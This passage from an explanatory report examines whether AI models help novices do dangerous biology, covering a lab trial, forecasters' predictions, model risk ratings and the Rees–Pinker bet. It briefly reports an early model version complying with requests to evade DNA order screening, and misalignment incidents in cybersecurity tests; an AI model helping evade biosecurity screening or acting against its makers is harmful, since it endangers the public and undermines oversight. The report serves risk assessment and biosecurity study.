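One of the model's inputs, how much AI helps people who have never done this kind of work, can be tested directly. Righetti became a senior author of the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released by then, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

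Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five in the other group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

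On smaller measures, AI seemed to help a little. In the AI group, 69% grew the cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless, but fairly good evidence that they did not multiply a beginner's chances by three or more.

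AI makes a much bigger difference when beginners work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique than to follow a description of one. The Virology Capabilities Test is also written, so if good written answers help beginners so little in the laboratory, that is another reason to think that the experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% was too large.

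### Who predicted the result

Before anyone outside the trial knew its results, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with 30 biosecurity experts in between. The virologists may have misjudged how often such work fails because they had forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. The groups are small, though, and Parry and colleagues don't think a single result can establish that forecasting skill matters more than expertise.

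XPT participants had underestimated how fast AI models would improve on tests, but nearly everyone overestimated how much a model that did well on tests would help a beginner.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and gave new estimates for 2028 of the risk of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The more accurate forecasters gave slightly lower estimates of the risk, but ten of those 15 were superforecasters, who tend to give low estimates anyway.

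The median fell by only a third, although the success rate with AI was a fifth of what the forecasters had predicted. This is reasonable if they thought beginners were a small part of the danger. Laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes don't depend on amateurs getting help from a chatbot, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. One of the trial's researchers notes in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

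The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

### Newer models

Those predictions may already be too low. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces to use. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of the group then succeeded, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

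The notebooks are evidence against this. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that would work. The success rate in the lab for people with a workable plan may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could well find a larger benefit.

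AI companies release new models faster than trials can test them. The essay for METR proposes running a trial about every six months, but the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies released four new frontier models during that time. The essay also warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help someone with more practice. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work.

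AI companies classify their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company reached the same conclusion about new weapons for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

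OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found the larger model highly capable but not a large advance over its predecessors in biology. It also found that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI fixed this fault before release, and versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Still, forecasts that rely on safeguards assume that someone will catch every such fault.

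Anthropic's classification seems to conflict with the trial, but the trial used models from a year earlier, and a company that is unsure has good reason to assume the worst. The classification describes what a model could help with. It isn't a probability, because it leaves out how many people would want that help and whether they would succeed. The criteria can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

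No one has run a comparable trial for the danger that an AI system acts against its makers. The nearest thing is again a company's verbal rating. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave. These ratings can't be compared with the XPT experts' 3%, because "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

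### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against the prediction, with the winnings going to charity.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out their reasons. Rees thought that biotechnology was putting great destructive power within reach of small groups and individuals, and that no government could enforce rules everywhere. Pinker answered that a kind of extreme event that has never happened probably won't happen soon. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought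 that people admire pessimists as serious and look down on optimists as naive, and that this distorts the odds people give.

The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) cited 1.8 million Covid deaths in 2020 and said it was already clear that Rees had won the bet. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed that the evidence wasn't good enough and put off the decision.

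In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to a December 2024 account by the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Otherwise the money would go to Pinker's side. Ridley thought Rees could hardly win under this rule, because most of the agencies had taken no position, one was Chinese, and another, Public Health England, no longer existed.

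Pinker was therefore about to win a bet that he thought he had probably lost, having told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a leak had become more likely. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) defended the rule because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, but accepted that winning "does not resolve the scientific question". The question is still open. In *COVID’s origins*, 23 members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the subject write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

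The bet is a poor test of who was the better forecaster, because it concerned one event and people still disagree about what that event was. The origin of Covid matters more for the base rate. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, people have caused at least one epidemic with over a million deaths in the 50 years since Asilomar. That is a rate of about 2% a year, well above the 0.3% that experts gave for a smaller epidemic. If the virus came from an animal, Covid doesn't count towards that rate. Even if it leaked, Covid would be an engineered pandemic only if someone had modified the virus first. A proven leak would also be weak evidence about the chance of extinction, because Covid killed well under 1% of humanity, and the forecasters disagree most about what it would take to kill the rest.
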